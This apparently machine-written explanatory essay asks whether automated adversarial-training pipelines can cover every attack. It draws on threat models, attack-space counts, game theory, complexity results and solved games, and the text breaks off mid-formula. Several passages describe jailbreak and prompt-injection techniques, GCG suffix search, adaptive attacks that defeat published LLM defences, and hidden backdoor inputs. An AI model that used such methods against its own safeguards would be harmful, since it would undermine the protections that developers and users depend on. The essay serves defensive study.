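# Can a training factory generate every possible adversary? The coverage limits of adversarial training

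## What it would mean to generate every adversary

In adversarial training, developers attack a machine-learning system, keep the attacks that work, and train the system on them so that it resists them next time. The adversary is whatever chooses the inputs or moves in an attack, which can be a person, a program, an opponent's strategy in a game, or another trained model. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after a change too small for a person to notice. Developers now also apply the method to chatbots and to software agents that read web pages and run commands for a user.

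People can write only so many attacks by hand, so developers automate the work with a training factory, a pipeline that runs in a loop. A generator produces an attack, and the pipeline runs it against the model. A judge, which may be a fixed rule or a second model, decides whether the attack succeeded. The pipeline then updates the model so that the attack is less likely to work again, and the loop restarts against the updated model. OpenAI used such a factory in training GPT-5.6, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026).

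Whether a training factory can generate every possible attack, or at least enough of them to represent the rest, depends largely on what "every" means. On some readings the task is far beyond even a factory that runs day and night, while on others it looks like a few days' work.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training down as a single optimisation problem with one part nested inside the other:

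$$W_\theta(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W_\theta(x,y)$$

The first line is the inner part, the attack, and the second is the training wrapped around it. Here $x$ is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all changes the attacker may make. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. So the $\max$ picks out the most damaging allowed change to one input, and $W_\theta(x,y)$ is the loss which that change causes. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case damage over inputs from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the $\min$ looks for the parameters that make the average as small as possible.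 In a factory, the generator works on the $\max$ and the update works on the $\min$. (For text, "$x+\delta$" is a loose way of writing "the input with an attack inserted".)

This formulation is attractive because it would cover attacks nobody has generated. If the loss is small at the worst point of $\mathcal{S}$, it is small at every other point too, and no allowed attack fools the model. But training this way requires finding the worst point. An idealised procedure that always returned it would be a search oracle, and for models of practical size developers have only approximations. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that one can often compute the worst-case loss in theory, by brute-force enumeration if necessary, but that the exact computation is usually intractable.

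Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent rather than enumerating every allowed change. The method starts from a random allowed change, repeatedly shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step leaves it. For each of five images, they ran this search from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that the search was already finding about the worst changes that gradient-based methods can reach. They acknowledged that this does not rule out an isolated change that is much worse.

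### Why the threat model comes first

Coverage is a share of the attack space $\mathcal{S}$, so it is undefined until a threat model specifies what $\mathcal{S}$ contains. A threat model states what an adversary may change, know and try, and what counts as success. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all attacks it allows. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could, for example, flip bits in the model's stored parameters or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

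Researchers on image classifiers settled on crude but exact limits on attacks, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that work on language models almost always leaves the attack space unbounded, since any text might draw out a harmful answer. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but exposes no interesting weakness.

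Judging whether an attack succeeded is also unreliable. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. In a training factory, this error affects the model as well as the measured success rate, because the update trains the model on whatever the judge labels a success.

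### Counting the attacks

Suppose the threat model is very generous to the defender: the attacker may write exactly 20 tokens and do nothing else. Tokens are the pieces into which a language model splits text, typically a word or part of a word, and Together AI's *tokens and tokenization* puts the usual vocabulary at roughly 50,000 to 200,000 of them. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each of 20 positions, the number of possible texts is

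$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

Suppose a factory tests a billion attacks every second, far more than is plausible for a large model. A century contains about $3.2\times10^9$ seconds, so in a hundred years the factory would test about $3\times10^{18}$ attacks, or roughly three in every $10^{82}$. It would finish all the three-token texts within the first twelve days, but the four-token texts alone would take more than three thousand years.

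Changing the assumptions hardly helps. A vocabulary of 50,000 lowers the total to about $10^{94}$, and one of 200,000 raises it to about $10^{106}$. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{50}$ were worth testing, $10^{50}$ would remain. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, called the input spaces of language models "beyond hyper-astronomically large" and dismissed brute-force enumeration for that reason.

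The factory could still eventually finish, in a limited sense. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the attack space as nested sets, one for each limit on text length. Each set is finite because a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of bounded length, though the sets together may be infinite. Under the model's assumptions about discovering attacks, and provided that the defender never loses a learned defence, every fixed length has a finite completion time. The result is correct, but that time can be impractically long. For the 20-token example, the billion-a-second factory needs $10^{91}$ seconds. An agent's attack space is also larger than a count of prompts suggests, since an attack can include the earlier conversation and the output of the agent's tools.

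Random sampling can't replace a full list either. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

An attacker, however, searches rather than sampling at random. GCG, an algorithm that uses a language model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each to optimise a 20-token suffix, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, reasonably cites this as an example of how slow and computationally demanding such attacks are, but the total of 256,000 queries is tiny compared with the $10^{100}$ needed to enumerate the space. A factory is worth building only because it can search. Search also favours the attacker, who needs one success, whereas a defender whose own search finds nothing has still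 examined almost none of the space.

### Single attacks, regions and techniques

"Every adversary" has at least three meanings, and claims about coverage often slide between them.

In the most literal sense, generating every adversary means generating every distinct text, image or sequence of moves that could be an attack. This is possible for some small games, but free text has too many possibilities even at a length of twenty tokens.

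In a looser sense, generating every adversary means generating at least one attack near every possible attack. If the model behaves similarly on similar inputs, a tester could spread attacks evenly through the space and use each result to judge the attacks nearby. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) quantifies the resulting guarantee. Let $\eta$ be the attacker's budget, the maximum distance an attack may move from the original input. Suppose the tested candidates form a $\delta$-cover, so that every point within distance $\eta-\delta$ of the original has a candidate no more than $\delta$ away, with $\delta \leq \epsilon\eta$ for some $\epsilon$ below one half. If no candidate succeeds, the model is robust to every attack within the smaller budget $\eta(1-2\epsilon)$. For example, if the budget is 10 units and $\delta$ is 1 unit, the model is robust out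 to 8 units when no candidate succeeds.

The proof holds for a linearised model, which replaces the real system with a straight-line approximation near the input, so the result is local. The bigger obstacle is the size of the cover. In a space with 100 independent dimensions, covering a cube with cubes half as wide takes $2^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{30}$, which is again too many for the billion-a-second factory to generate in any practical time. For text, someone must also first choose a measure of distance under which nearby texts have similar effects on the model, which is hard because changing one word can turn a refusal into compliance.

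Generating every adversary could also mean generating every technique. A technique is a method that many attacks share, such as wrapping a forbidden request in fiction, and there may not be very many of them. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied 32 papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. They argue that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills. The paper's project page lists 16,901 extracted skills, which compress to about 397 primitives. A factory can test all 397 and, up to a point, their combinations. There are about $3\times10^{14}$ ways to choose seven primitives out of 397, and the imaginary factory could test each combination once in under four days. However, each combination has countless possible wordings, and one test covers only one of them.

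*SoK* (2026) applies the same idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, often in a document or web page that an agent reads, to make a model follow instructions its developer or user would not want. It sorts these attacks into six classes by how the attacker constructs them, and proposes measuring coverage by which classes a tester has tried rather than by how many prompts. No controlled comparison has yet shown that testing by class finds more.

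Counting techniques reveals repetition that success rates miss. *AutoPI* (2026) defines coverage as the share of techniques in a catalogue that produce at least one successful attack on a fixed target. An attacker who breaks a hundred scenarios with the same trick gets a high success rate but low coverage. Automated generators are prone to this problem, known as mode collapse, in which they keep rewording one successful technique. However, if a model resisted every attack, coverage would be zero even for an attacker who had tried the whole catalogue. Coverage therefore measures which techniques work against one target, not which ones the attacker generated.

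A more fundamental limit of any such count is that its denominator is a list somebody wrote, so a technique missing from the list does not lower the score. *AutoPI* raises a related worry about circularity, since it builds its attacks from the same catalogue that later scores them, and it adds a measure of diversity that uses no catalogue. This measure helps show whether the attacks differ from one another, but it cannot identify techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

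### Training can reach further than the list

A trained model can resist attacks that were absent from its training, but the counting so far has treated it as a lookup table that resists only the attacks it was trained on. The same parameters process every input, so an update that blocks one attack also changes the response to others. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against projected gradient descent alone and found that the networks withstood a wide range of other attacks. Dabas and colleagues trained language models on varied combinations of skills and improved their resistance to jailbreaks absent from the training data. A separate theory addresses how many adversaries a defender must train against to be safe from the rest.

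Generalisation can also fail badly. Wallace and colleagues warn that collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model quickly overfits to the patterns in them and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues make a stronger claim, based partly on the history of image classifiers. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, and that meaningful robustness has come only from optimising new attacks inside the training loop. Even then, it extends only to the kind of attack the loop was searching for. If they are right, a factory is useful less for the attacks it accumulates than for continuing to search for new ones against the current model.

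### Known attacks, held-out attacks and adaptive attackers

Whether training has generalised is something to measure, and developers measure it in three ways that are easy to confuse.

One test is to replay attacks from the training set. A model that fails has not learned from its training, but one that passes may only have memorised the attacks.

Defenders can test on attacks they kept out of training. This gives better evidence, though how much better depends on how they split the attacks. If the test set consists of reworded training attacks, it measures little more than memory. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* split attacks by date. It built its dictionary of primitives from attacks before 15 August 2024, then tested whether the dictionary could account for later ones. A split by date comes closer to the defender's real situation, but every attack in the test set still predates the finished defence,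 so none was designed with that defence in mind.

Or they can use an adaptive attacker, who searches for new attacks against the defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, knowing the defence and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but far from sufficient.

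The gap between these measurements can be very large. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of the 12. One was MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, succeeded against it 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran an adaptive search against the same model in the same setting, the success rate was 96%.

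Even a 96% success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and so is any lower rate measured against a better defence. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. A developer who relied only on the automated search would have judged almost a third of those cases safe.

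The result of an adaptive attack also goes out of date when the defence changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, and adds that after any change to the defence, the attacker must take the new version into account. A training factory changes the defence on every pass through its loop. Once developers train on an adaptive attacker's successes, those successes become known attacks, and the next measurement needs a new search.

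The effort behind that search matters as much as its result. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker against the same model succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and they don't accept a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. Someone protecting a low-value system might reasonably care how much effort an attack takes.

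Casper describes the remaining problem as a gap between the failures developers have identified and the ones they have not foreseen, and sets the aims of shrinking that gap and estimating its size. Pursuing these aims for any system, from a checkers program to an agent that reads a user's e-mail, means answering four questions. How large is the attack space under the stated threat model? What did the factory generate, counted in single attacks, regions or techniques? What did a new attacker still find afterwards? How much effort did the search take for the factory and for the attacker?

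## How many adversaries a defender must meet in theory

A factory that tested a billion attacks a second would never get through all the 20-token texts, but a defender may not need to meet them all. Game theory shows that a much smaller set of opponents can be enough, with a size that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. For $10^{500}$ attacks, that is tens of thousands of opponents. However, the proofs assume that someone can find the right opponents, and finding them is most of the difficulty of adversarial training.

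### Attack and defence as a game

Suppose an attacker can choose among $N$ attacks and a developer among $M$ defenders, where a defender is one complete setting of a model's parameters. The $M$ defenders include only models that still do their ordinary work, because a model that refused every request would beat every attack. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if attack $j$ succeeds against defender $i$, and 0 if it fails. The attacker's gain is the developer's loss, so this is a zero-sum game.

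The developer often does better by choosing at random. Take two defenders and two attacks, and suppose that each defender stops a different one of the attacks and falls to the other. An attacker who knows which defender is in use always succeeds. If the developer flips a coin before every attempt, either attack succeeds only half the time. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the developer uses defender $i$, and $q_j$ for the probability that the attacker uses attack $j$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that going first costs neither side anything, so long as both may randomise:

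$$v=\min_{p}\max_{j}\sum_i p_i A_{ij}=\max_{q}\min_{i}\sum_j q_j A_{ij}$$

Here the value of the game, $v$, is the share of attempts that succeed when both sides play as well as they can.

An optimal mixture may need a separate probability for each of the $M$ defenders, and $M$ is astronomically large. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, showed that a short and crude mixture does nearly as well. For any margin $\epsilon$, there is a list of about

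$$k=\frac{\ln N}{2\epsilon^2}$$

defenders, repeats allowed, such that no attack succeeds more than $v+\epsilon$ of the time against a defender picked uniformly from the list.

To prove this, suppose we draw $k$ defenders independently at random from the optimal mixture and fix one attack. The attack beats each drawn defender with probability at most $v$. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expectation, the chance that the attack beats at least a share $v+\epsilon$ of them is at most $e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. With $N$ attacks, the expected number that do this well is at most $Ne^{-2k\epsilon^2}$, which is below one when $k$ exceeds $\ln(N)/(2\epsilon^2)$. Because the number of such attacks is always a whole number, an average below one means that for some draw there are none, and that draw is the list.

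If the attacker writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, then $N=10^{500}$ and $\ln N\approx1{,}151$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the list needs about 57,600 defenders. The 20-token space of $10^{100}$ texts needs about 11,500. Making the attack space ten times larger adds only about 115 defenders to the list, whatever the space's original size. Greater precision adds far more. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the 57,600 become 5.8 million.

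The 57,600 are models in a mixture, and the theorem doesn't give the number of attacks a developer would have to generate to train them. Its guarantee is also relative to $v$, so the defence can still be poor. If the best possible mixture loses 60% of the time, the short list loses up to 70%. The proof draws the list from the optimal mixture, which the developer doesn't have. Lipton and Young mention simple greedy algorithms that build the list directly from the table of payoffs, but for 100-token attacks the table has $10^{500}$ columns.

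A second theorem in the same paper needs fewer defenders but guarantees only that, for each attack, at least one defender on the list stops it. Suppose that some mixture of defenders stops every attack at least half the time. Then $k$ random draws from it all fail against a fixed attack with probability at most $2^{-k}$, and 1,661 defenders are enough for $10^{500}$ attacks. But once an attack arrives, the developer must know which of the 1,661 to trust.

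### What a short list of attacks is good for

Lipton and Young's result is symmetric, so choosing uniformly among about $\ln(M)/(2\epsilon^2)$ attacks is enough to make each of the $M$ defenders fail at a rate of at least $v-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, that is roughly 35 attacks for each bit needed to describe the model. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 550 billion attacks, a very large number, but one that does not depend on $N$.

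The theorem only partly answers whether a finite training set can represent every adversary. It guarantees that no defender does much better than $v$ on the list, but not that a defender who does well on the list will do well off it. The guarantee is weakest in the case developers hope for, where some defender resists everything and $v=0$. Every list then satisfies the theorem, including an empty one, and a model that memorised the listed attacks could still fail on all the others.

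A short list of inputs can show that a whole class of models is inadequate. Lipton and Young apply the theorem to circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates, that sort $n$-bit inputs into two groups. If the task needs a circuit at least $27n$ times larger than size $s$, then for large enough $n$ there is a collection of only $9s$ inputs on which every circuit of size $s$ gets at least a sixth wrong. They call this collection an anti-checker. In adversarial training terms, a modest set of attacks could in principle prove that no model of a given size is robust, but no such set proves that a particular model is robust.

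### Adding one best response at a time

Both theorems establish that short lists exist without showing how to find them. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced a method for finding them in 2003, the double oracle algorithm. It never writes down the full table of payoffs. It begins with one arbitrary defender and one arbitrary attack, and repeats four steps:

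1. Solve the small game that contains only the defenders and attacks collected so far. This gives a mixture of each.
2. Search all $N$ attacks for the best response to the mixture of defenders, and add it to the collection.
3. Search all $M$ defenders for the best response to the mixture of attacks, and add it too.
4. Stop if neither search has turned up anything new.

Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, $v$. The success rate of the attack from step 2 is the upper bound, because the developer could play the current mixture and never lose more often than that. The failure rate of the defender from step 3 is the lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, both mixtures are optimal. A user who wants to save time can stop once the bounds are close.

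Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the generator and the update of a training factory. But the algorithm keeps every earlier defender and recomputes how to mix them, whereas a factory usually overwrites its one model, so an old attack can start working again.

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that had to cross a room while an opponent placed sensors to watch it. The algorithm finished in 14 to 47 rounds, and on one map it took 18 seconds, compared with 8,713 seconds for solving the full game directly. The robot's best response to a fixed mixture of sensors is a shortest path, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds exactly and fast, though this search still used at least 90% of the running time. Defenders of language models have no such fast, exact way to find a best response.

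The algorithm always finishes because it eventually runs out of strategies to add, but it can have to add every one first. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, looked for games that force it to do so. In their first example, one player picks a string of $k$ bits and the opponent tries to guess it. Perfect play randomizes over all $2^k$ strings, so the algorithm has to add them all. This example is fairly harmless, because the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of perfect play after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

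Their more troubling example is a game in which two players each name a number below $2^k$. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. Perfect play is to name the largest number available. But the best response to any mixture is never more than one above the highest number in it, because a narrow win scores double, so the algorithm climbs at most one number per round. Starting from random choices, it needs on the order of $2^k$ rounds (about a trillion for $k=40$) to get close to perfect play, even though a single strategy would be enough and each side has a perfect search oracle.

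In an attack space with this shape, the best reply to the current defence would always be a slight escalation of the last attack. Nobody has shown that prompts or images behave like that, and experience with large games is more encouraging. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough to reach strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate, such as Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The best responses in those games are approximations found by reinforcement learning. The number of rounds a factory needs therefore has to be found by experiment, since the logarithm in the existence theorem does not determine it.

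### Building one robust model from ordinary training

Developers want one robust predictor more than they want a mixture of 57,600 models, and they already have good methods for training ordinary ones. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, asked how often one must call an ordinary learning algorithm, treated as a black box, to get robustness out of it. Let $U$ be the largest number of changes that the threat model allows to any one example. Their method needs a number of calls that grows with $(\log U)^2$, and the number of training examples it needs does not depend on $U$ at all. (For images, other theorems tie the data and parameters that robustness requires to the number of dimensions.)

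The method is a form of boosting, a standard technique for combining weak predictors into a strong one. It makes a copy of every training example for every allowed change and gives each copy a weight. In each round, the learner trains a new predictor on a small sample of copies drawn by weight. Copies that the new predictor gets right lose weight, so the next sample favours those the predictors still get wrong. After enough rounds, a majority vote of the predictors is right on every copy. Each round removes a constant fraction of what is left, which is why the logarithm appears, much as in Lipton and Young's proof.

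Some dependence on $U$ is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues show this by constructing a learner that does no more than its guarantee requires. When asked for a predictor with error at most $\epsilon$, it returns one that leaves about a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of the remaining mistakes, and it provides no other information until the next call. Eliminating every mistake therefore takes at least $\log(U)/\log(2/\epsilon)$ calls, which is 385 for $U=10^{500}$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. The upper bound, ignoring constants, is over a million. Either number would be manageable for an algorithm that trains quickly but impractical for a model that takes months to train.

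These results assume that some available predictor makes no mistakes under any allowed change. They also measure only calls to the learner and leave out other work, such as copying every example for every change, which takes time and memory proportional to $U$ itself. Montasser and colleagues call this more concerning than the logarithmic dependence on $U$, and consider what would make the copying unnecessary.

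The most realistic replacement Montasser and colleagues consider is a mistake oracle. Given a predictor and an example, it either confirms that no allowed change causes an error or returns one that does. It is slightly weaker than a search oracle because it can return any successful attack, and they note that ordinary adversarial training fits this description exactly. But with a mistake oracle and a black-box learner, the worst case requires at least $U$ oracle calls, so the number of calls is no longer logarithmic in $U$. The construction behind this bound randomly assigns the allowed changes to two classes, and the learner reveals so little about the assignment that the algorithm has to discover it more or less one change at a time.

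A better learner restores the good news. An online learner updates after every example, and some online learners come with a mistake bound $B$, a limit on the number of errors they can ever make before they have learned the task. With such a learner, the number of oracle calls is at most

$$\frac{2B}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{B}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated error rate and $\delta$ the tolerated chance that the whole procedure fails. $U$ has disappeared from the formula. Take the task of learning which of 100 yes-or-no features trigger an alarm, where any one of them is enough. Here $B=100$, and with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ about 15,000 calls suffice, even if an attacker can turn each example into any of an enormous number of others. What decides the number of adversaries, on this account, is how much the learner takes from each one. Large neural networks come with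 no such mistake bound of useful size, so a developer cannot read off how many attacks would be enough.

### How hard it is to find a best response

Each of these procedures relies on a search that never fails. If the attack search in the double oracle algorithm returns something weaker than the best response, the upper bound on $v$ is too low, and the algorithm may stop and report that the defender is safer than it is. Real generators fall well short of this requirement. Rullo (2026) points out in *Phantomware* that programs that rewrite malware to evade a detector cannot guarantee a diverse set of variants, or even a single successful one.

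Better engineering will narrow that gap, but there are reasons to think it cannot close the gap in general. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies classifiers built from ReLU networks, which combine sums, multiplications by constants and the function $\max(0,x)$. It shows that deciding whether an allowed change fools such a network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check. Here, the proposed solution is an attack, and running the model on it shows whether it works. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in NP, so a fast method that always determined whether an attack exists would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

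The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. ReLU networks can compute such formulas, and Marro and Lombardi build one that changes its answer exactly when the attacker's input encodes a satisfying assignment. Anyone who can always find an attack when one exists can therefore solve 3-SAT.

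Training a robust network is harder still. Compare the two questions for a single input $x$, where $S(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker can turn it into:

$$\text{attack:}\quad \exists\, x'\in S(x):\ f_\theta(x')\neq f_\theta(x)$$

$$\text{defence:}\quad \exists\,\theta\ \ \forall\, x'\in S(x):\ f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

An attacker needs only one input that works, while the developer needs one permitted setting of the parameters that works for all inputs in the set. Marro and Lombardi prove that the developer's problem is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains the problems that would be no harder than NP problems for somebody who could solve any NP problem instantly. Computer scientists generally expect this class to be strictly harder than NP. If they are right, even an oracle that found a successful attack whenever one existed would not make robust training easy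 in the worst case, because the developer would still have to find parameters that resist every attack.

The asymmetry applies to defences built in at training time. Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that attacks each incoming input to measure how close it is to a change of answer. If that attack is exact, running the defence is NP-hard and the attacker's problem rises to $\Sigma_2^P$. This reverses the asymmetry, but it may require an enormous computation for every query. If the attack is inexact, as ordinary attacks are, the guarantee is only partial.

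Researchers have proved that these problems are complete for their classes. The claim that they have no fast solution depends on the standard but unproven assumption that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. One reason people give for believing this is that many researchers have looked for a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) says this is "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

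The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables, for some fixed $c>0$. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, ignoring a polynomial factor. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies checked proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Results that assumed the hypothesis, such as the claim that finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time, may still be true, but they need new proofs. The same applies to any argument that attack search must take exponential time because 3-SAT does.

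The refutation does not provide a fast attack. The new running time is still far more than polynomial, so it does not affect NP-completeness. The improvement over the old bound also grows very slowly with the number of variables. With natural logarithms, and ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent for a million variables is still about $0.7n$. An algorithm for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if that problem can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. Fortnow gives Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem as examples where the translation adds so many variables that the new algorithm offers no improvement.

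### Replacing a continuous adversary with a finite list

The logarithmic bounds also require $N$ to be finite. An attacker who can move an input by any real-valued amount has infinitely many attacks, so the bounds don't apply. Developers test a finite list of candidates anyway, and *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* gives a covering condition under which this is legitimate. If the candidates lie within 1 unit of every point they must cover, its guarantee shrinks a budget of 10 units to 8, because in the straight-line approximation the best candidate shifts the model's score at least 80% as far as the best continuous attack could.

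The number of random candidates needed also grows exponentially with the dimension, as the size of a cover does. The theorem for random samples also requires them to spread through every dimension of the space, and a discrete set of paraphrases written by a program does not do this.

A tester can avoid this problem by knowing which direction to search. For a fixed classifier in the straight-line approximation, the score changes fastest along a single direction, which the tester can calculate from the model's derivatives. Five candidates along that direction, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units, get 90% of the way to the worst case, however many dimensions there are. This largely explains why gradient-based attacks work so well in spaces too large to enumerate. But the direction is specific to one classifier, so a factory has to find it again each time it updates its model, and the approximation may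 fail altogether far from the original input.

Without a cover or a known direction, a failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists. Suppose a tester runs the same search on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no attack. The tester can be 95% confident that this search would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar inputs. That bound applies only to this search, so a different attacker could still succeed on all 1,000 inputs.

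### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

A model can be unsafe even if finding its weaknesses is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns a method that must work on every network, including networks constructed to be difficult. Marro and Lombardi say they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely such networks are to arise in practice. They would have preferred results about typical networks, but those require assumptions about the training data and are very difficult to prove.

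Their own experiments suggest that typical attacks can be easy. They trained networks on two standard image sets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and kept the networks small enough for an exact method to compute the smallest change to an image that alters the answer. They then ran seven ordinary attacks on each image and kept the smallest change found. On average, it was only 2% to 5% larger than the true minimum. In some restricted settings, fast attacks provably exist, for example against classifiers trained on data whose features are statistically independent.

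This comparison is possible only on small networks, so it is unclear how far the 2% to 5% carries over to a large language model. Regardless, worst-case hardness matters far more to the defender. An attacker needs only one attack that works and can skip difficult inputs. A developer who wants to claim that no attack exists has to settle the difficult inputs too, and for ReLU networks, proving that an input has no successful attack is complete for coNP, the counterpart of NP. Marro and Lombardi expect the gap between attack and defence to show up in practice, because "for all" problems like the developer's are much harder to solve than 3-SAT in other fields too, and because attackers have broken one published defence after another. This evidence is suggestive, but their theorem does not prove that the gap occurs in practice.

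Many attacks are easy to find, but not all. Someone who builds a model can use cryptography to hide inputs that make it misbehave, so that finding them is computationally hard for a defender.

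## Checkers, poker and StarCraft: from complete solutions to a league of opponents

For a few games, researchers have computed a strategy that answers everything an opponent could do. Checkers (8×8 draughts) has about $5\times10^{20}$ possible positions, so a program that examined a billion per second would need almost 16,000 years to see them all. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) nevertheless presented a strategy that never loses, whichever colour it plays, from a computation that visited fewer than one position in three million. Researchers have since solved a two-player form of poker by a different method. StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time, is too large for either method, so researchers building a program to play it went back to collecting opponents for it to train against.

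### One reply to every move

If a game lasts $d$ moves, counting both players' moves, with $b$ choices at each, there are $b^d$ ways to play it. A proof that Black never loses must cover every move that White, the adversary, could make, but only the move that the strategy plays on each of Black's turns. The number of lines grows only on White's turns, so the proof must cover about $b^{d/2}$ of them.

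With $b=10$ and $d=20$, the count falls from $10^{20}$ to $10^{10}$. A factory that checked a billion lines a second would need about 3,000 years to check $10^{20}$ lines and ten seconds to check $10^{10}$. Proving that the game is a draw also requires a strategy for White, which raises the ten seconds to roughly twenty.

In the checkers proof, Schaeffer and colleagues examined all seven White replies to one of Black's seven possible opening moves and found that Black could always at least draw. For each of the other six opening moves, they needed only one White reply that stopped Black from winning.

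The exponent is halved only in the best case, when the program picks a good reply at once. In practice, it often examined replies that turned out not to matter. The group's programs ran a separate search on each of about 15.1 million positions, and the trimmed proof needed only 3.3 million of them.

They also worked backward from the end of the game. Starting with a single piece on the board, they computed the correct result for every position with ten pieces or fewer, $3.9\times10^{13}$ in all. Checkers forces players to capture when they can, so games soon reach positions in this database. The forward search took roughly another $10^{14}$ steps. The project ran from 1989 to 2007 with one long break, at times on more than 200 processors.

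By 1996 the group's playing program, Chinook, was already much stronger than any human, but that did not show that it could never lose. The proof shows that the strategy it contains can never lose from the normal starting position, provided the computation is free of errors. The group checked its results and had parts of them verified independently. The guarantee does not extend to an opponent who could set up an arbitrary position, which would take a database of all $5\times10^{20}$ positions to cover.

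### Poker and the exact worst case

This approach doesn't work in poker, because the cards are hidden and one fixed reply to every move is no longer enough. A player who always raises with strong hands and folds weak ones soon reveals how strong each hand is. Good play has to be partly random, and the right probability of each action with one hand depends on how the player would have played the others.

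*Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) studies the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, with two players, fixed bet sizes and a limit on the number of raises. The game has $3.16\times10^{17}$ possible states, but players cannot tell many of them apart because they cannot see their opponent's cards, which leaves $3.19\times10^{14}$ distinct decision points.

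Their algorithm, CFR+, plays both sides against each other and learns from regret. At each decision point, the regret $R_t(a)$ for an action $a$ records how much more the player would have won, over the rounds so far, by taking that action instead of following its strategy. If $r_t(a)$ is the regret from the latest round, the update is

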